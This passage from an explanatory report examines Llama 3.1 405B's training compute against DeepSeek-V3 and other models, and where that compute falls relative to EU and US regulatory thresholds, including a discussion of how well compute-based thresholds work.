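| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.8×10^25 | 3.3×10^24 |
| ECI, October 2025 | 128 | 132 |

The two models were trained on almost the same amount of text, so nearly all the difference in compute comes from the difference in active parameters. DeepSeek's 400 tokens per active parameter is 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that this multiple was typical of recent open-weight models.

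Sparse design probably accounts for a large part of the saving. Nesov infers from published experiments that a dense model needs about three times as much compute to match a model with eight times as many total parameters as active ones, and about six times as much to match one with 30 times as many. DeepSeek-V3 has 18 times as many, which suggests a factor of four or five. Llama used 11.5 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3, so sparsity leaves a factor of about 2.5 unexplained, as well as DeepSeek's higher score.

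Better data and algorithms could plausibly account for that gap, although their effects are hard to measure separately. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports about 2.5 times better scaling efficiency than Kimi K2, the company's model from a year earlier, from changes to the architecture, training and data. More sparsity can't be the reason, because K3 has 27 total parameters for each active one, while K2 has 31, calculated from figures in the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025). But this is Moonshot's comparison of its own models, and it covers a longer period than the five months between Llama and DeepSeek-V3.

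Reinforcement learning and other post-training can raise scores with little extra compute. DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025, and its ECI rose from 132 to 136 while the compute in Epoch AI's table stayed the same. DeepSeek-R1 starts from V3 and is trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length. Its May 2025 version scores 140 with about 18% more compute than V3. Llama 3.1 405B scores only 2.4 points more than Llama 3.1 70B, with 4.8 times the compute. This comparison favours post-training a little, because many of the benchmarks reward the step-by-step reasoning that R1 was trained to do, but it shows why a model's rank by pre-training compute is now a poor predictor of its rank by ability.

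Distillation, which means training a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, makes compute figures harder to interpret because the student benefits from the teacher's training, but the 6ND rule counts only the student's. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scores 134 in the same table with 2.2×10^24 FLOP, a seventeenth of the 405B's compute, but Meta distilled it from a much larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot trained nine teacher models for Kimi K3 and distilled them into one model.

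Compute estimates that use active parameters in the 6ND rule also don't reflect a sparse model's total size. A dense model with 37 billion parameters and the same training data would get the same compute figure as DeepSeek-V3, despite having far less capacity to store what it learned. DeepSeek's chips had to hold all 671 billion parameters and pass data to one another.

A tenth of the FLOP also doesn't necessarily mean a tenth of the cost. Sparse models often use chips less efficiently. Beam averaged 18% MFU, compared with about 40% for Llama, and at those rates each counted operation takes up more than twice as much of a chip's capacity. But DeepSeek did much of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which H100-class chips can process up to twice as fast as the 16-bit numbers Meta used, and the 6ND rule counts both kinds of operation the same.

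## Where the run falls against compute thresholds in law

Laws aimed at the most advanced AI models usually identify them by training compute, using one of two thresholds. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP, and US rules have generally used 10^26. Llama 3.1 405B's training compute falls between them, at 3.8 times the EU threshold and 38% of the US one.

Meta's figure leaves out too little compute to put the run above the US threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Even the highest estimate of the total, 4.6×10^25 FLOP, is less than half of that. To reach the threshold, Meta would have had to use 1.6 times as much compute on post-training and other extras as on pre-training. That would have been extraordinary in 2024, but it isn't now. A 2026 model with the same pre-training compute as Llama could well end up above 10^26 FLOP if its developer put as large a share of compute into post-training as Reflection did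 for Beam.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Status in December 2026 | Covers Llama 3.1 405B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | In force | Yes |
| US executive order 14110 | 10^26 | Revoked, January 2025 | No |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26, plus a cost test | Vetoed, September 2024 | No |
| US export rule on model weights | 10^26, closed weights only | Withdrawn, May 2025 | No |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | In force since January 2026 | No |
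| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Takes effect January 2027 | No |

### What the EU threshold means for Meta

Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act classes such a model as posing systemic risk, so its provider must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks.

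The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these rules, although only the EU's Court of Justice can do so authoritatively. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. Because developers reserve their chips well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before pre-training starts. The estimate needs two significant figures and should be accurate to within 30%. Meta's figure of 3.8×10^25 would be well above the threshold even with a 30% error either way, which gives a range of 2.7 to 4.9×10^25.

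The Act's threshold applies to cumulative compute, and the guidelines include nearly all compute that makes the model more capable. For Llama, that means pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, including answers that Meta discarded. It also includes training each version that Meta averaged into the final model. Safety tests and the training of the separate model that scored the answers don't count. The guidelines also exclude experiments that improve a model only through what people learn from them. This exclusion should cover the small runs Meta used to choose the model's size. Llama's total under these rules is probably about 4.1×10^25 FLOP.

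A provider whose model is over the threshold can still argue that it isn't among the most advanced. The provider has to supply the evidence, such as benchmark scores, and can't rely on safeguards it has added. The Commission says it will compare the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification, and it expects that standard to rise. Meta would have struggled to make this case in July 2024, when Llama ranked second on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The model now shares 169th place, so the argument looks fairly strong, although the guidelines also give weight to how far a model exceeds the threshold.

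Llama 3.1 came out nine days before the AI Act entered into force. Its duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. But providers of models already on the EU market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. On a natural reading, this deadline also covers notification, so Meta may not have had to do anything about this model yet.

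Neither Meta nor the Commission seems to have said publicly whether Meta has given notice of the model or plans to contest its status. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice, which is the simplest way for a provider to show that it complies. According to the guidelines, companies that don't sign have to explain how they comply by other means and may face more requests for information.

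The Act exempts providers of some open-source models from supplying technical documentation and, if they are outside the EU, from appointing a representative there. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, so it doesn't apply to the 405B model. Meta's licence would also disqualify the model, because it requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for separate permission, and the guidelines list such user limits as an example of what disqualifies a licence. The two smaller Llama 3.1 models have the same licence, so they don't qualify either, even though their training compute was below 10^25 FLOP.

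### How much further training makes someone else responsible

Anyone can download Llama 3.1 405B and train it further. The guidelines treat a company that does this as the provider of a new model if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. With Meta's figure, the limit is:

3.8×10^25 ÷ 3 = 1.27×10^25 FLOP

By the 6ND rule, that is enough to train the model on another 5.2 trillion tokens. On 16,384 H100s running at Meta's usual speed, it would take about 22 days. It is also about 40 times what Meta's own fine-tuning seems to have used, so hardly anyone who adapts the model will come close. A company that did exceed the limit would have to notify the Commission, because a new model built this way from one with systemic risk inherits the presumption. (Strictly, the third applies to cumulative compute, which would raise the limit to around 1.4×10^25.)

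If a company can't find out or estimate how much compute went into the original model, the guidelines replace the limit with a third of 10^25, or 3.3×10^24 FLOP. Because Meta published its figure, companies can put almost four times that much compute into modifying Llama before they take on a provider's duties.

The one-third rule is a reasonable guide to when a model has gained new abilities, but a poor one to when someone has made it more dangerous. In 2023, Pranav Gade and colleagues reported undoing the safety training of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200. The European Commission calls the rule "indicative" and says it may change.

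### The growing number of models above 10^25

When EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, few models were above its threshold. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33, only four of them from 2023: GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Inflection-2 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra. It listed another 22 that it thought were probably below the threshold but couldn't confidently rule out.

Of the 33 models, 25 had compute estimates. Six of these estimates were higher than Llama 3.1 405B's figure, and only two, for Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, were above 10^26 FLOP. The choice between the two thresholds therefore makes a big difference to how many models a law covers.

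Epoch AI rated only nine of its compute estimates as high-precision, including the one for Llama 3.1 405B. It based many of the others on benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. With Llama 3.1 405B left out of the data, the method gave 2.6×10^25 FLOP for that model, which is too low but on the correct side of both thresholds. With the whole Llama 3 family left out, it gave 2.0×10^25 FLOP for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, which used 6.3×10^24. That error would wrongly put the model above the EU threshold. Regulators can therefore use benchmark scores to decide which developers to question, but not to determine whether a model close to a threshold exceeds it.

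### US rules

The 10^26 figure entered US policy through President Biden's executive order 14110 of October 2023. The order required developers of models trained with more compute than that to tell the government about their training runs, security measures and safety tests. It set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

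California's SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost over $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold.

SB 53 requires developers of models above 10^26 FLOP to report serious safety incidents, and it places further duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. An analysis by the California Assembly gives the reporting deadline as 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, and notes that legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits. The law counts compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and later modifications, so a company that started from Llama would need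 to add about 6.2×10^25 FLOP to reach the threshold, five times as much as under the EU's one-third rule.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same 10^26 threshold. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. No federal threshold is in force. The leading bills in Congress include the FRONTIER Act. Its November revision adds a risk category for AI that improves itself, Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026). None of the bills had become law by early December.

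The one US rule written specifically for model weights would not have covered Llama 3.1 405B, because the model's weights are public and its training compute was below the rule's threshold. The Commerce Department issued the rule in January 2025, requiring licences to export the weights of certain closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted open-weight models because the department judged that the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks for the time being. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight ones, since restricting those would achieve little. The department withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying.

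### Does compute pick out the right models?

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds in a 2024 paper. They argued that training compute is easy to measure, that developers know it before they train a model, and that outsiders can check it. It also tends to rise with capability, and a high threshold spares small developers. They saw compute as a first filter to find models that regulators should examine more closely, and didn't want it to decide what a developer must do.

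Meta fixed the compute budget for Llama 3.1 405B in advance, and outsiders can check the figure. The EU's compute threshold would have covered the model, which deserved attention when it came out.

The outside checks depended on Meta's willingness to publish, although a regulator with the power to demand records could check closed models too.

Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere's research lab, opposed fixed compute thresholds the same year, arguing that they would miss dangerous models and soon go out of date. Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, because better data, better algorithms and extra computation when the model is used can all make it more capable without a larger training run.

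Hooker's prediction came true within five months of Llama's release, when DeepSeek-V3 scored higher than Llama with 3.3×10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. Llama is still above the threshold, even though well over a hundred models now outscore it. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from April 2026, is 3% below 10^25 FLOP, so a little uncounted post-training could put it over the threshold and make the presumption apply.

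Distillation makes the problem worse, because the EU guidelines exclude the compute used to train a teacher model. Llama 4 Maverick is well below the threshold, but it was distilled from Llama 4 Behemoth, whose training run was larger than Llama 3.1 405B's. Epoch AI estimated Behemoth's training compute at 5.2×10^25 FLOP while it was still in training.

The EU can correct both kinds of mistake, since the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk and providers can contest the presumption for a model above it. This is close to the filter Heim and Koessler had in mind, though it relies on regulators noticing the right models in time. *California SB 53* (2025) has no similar way to bring in a model below 10^26 FLOP, but the California Legislature acknowledges in its findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may eventually pose catastrophic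 risks and require further legislation.

Part of the disagreement is about which of two aims a threshold should serve, since no single number can serve both for long. A threshold meant to cover the most advanced models of the day should rise as training runs grow, and Llama should eventually fall below it. The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities implies roughly this approach. A threshold meant to cover every model with a particular dangerous capability should instead fall as training becomes more efficient. To keep covering models as capable as Llama, the EU would have had to lower its threshold to about 3×10^24 FLOP by the end of 2024.

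### Anthropic's disclosure and its case for 10^25

Critics of the US threshold gained evidence on 4 December 2026, when Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. The Chinese news site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish credited many recent gains to better algorithms. On this account, developers have advanced the frontier with at most 2.6 times Llama's compute. The ratio would be lower if both figures covered post-training, which only Anthropic's does.

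In March 2025, the academic Ethan Mollick passed on a message from Anthropic that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wasn't a 10^26 FLOP model and that future models would be much bigger (quoted in Willison, 2025).

McCandlish argued that a 10^26 FLOP threshold on its own can miss capable models, and said that because of it, regulation had already failed to cover an incident involving Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. In June, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) had proposed a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. It would cover only developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least annually, and a threshold based on capabilities might follow. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains more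 efficiently and so has more models between the two thresholds.

This proposal would cut the US threshold tenfold, to match Europe's. It would cover a new model trained with as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B, and Meta easily spends enough to be a covered developer. It would still not cover efficient models such as DeepSeek-V3.

The first replies on LessWrong were mostly about international agreements. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the news "really bad" for proposals that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because developers might be able to build dangerous models on smaller, unmonitored ones. Another commenter thought that secret projects would be easier than planners had assumed, and that a pause in AI development therefore couldn't last as long.

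Vladimir Nesov was less alarmed, noting in the same discussion that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more than 10^26 FLOP. Nesov gave the example of Claude Fable 5.0. If it took 3×10^26 FLOP and training has since become three times as efficient, matching it would still take about 10^26 FLOP. These figures are guesses, and Nesov lowered some earlier estimates in response to the disclosure. The estimate for a larger model that Anthropic plans to train in 2027 fell from 6×10^27 to 1.5×10^27 FLOP, partly because Nesov now assumes 16-bit arithmetic instead of 8-bit. These revisions make the earlier evidence that closed labs have kept to the fivefold trend look weaker.

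AI companies are also considering measures other than compute. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that labs agree on limits based partly on pre-training loss, and not cross each one until they can monitor their models well enough. Loss would reflect efficiency gains that a FLOP count misses. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pre-training loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss alone would miss whatever that later training adds.

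Whichever measure governments choose, a stricter rule can do little about a model that people have already downloaded. The European Commission can ask a provider to recall a model from the market, and *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends giving the state power to order emergency shutdowns. The developer of a closed model can comply by switching off access. Meta could take down its own download page and end its hosting deals for Llama 3.1 405B, but it cannot delete the copies others have made since July 2024.
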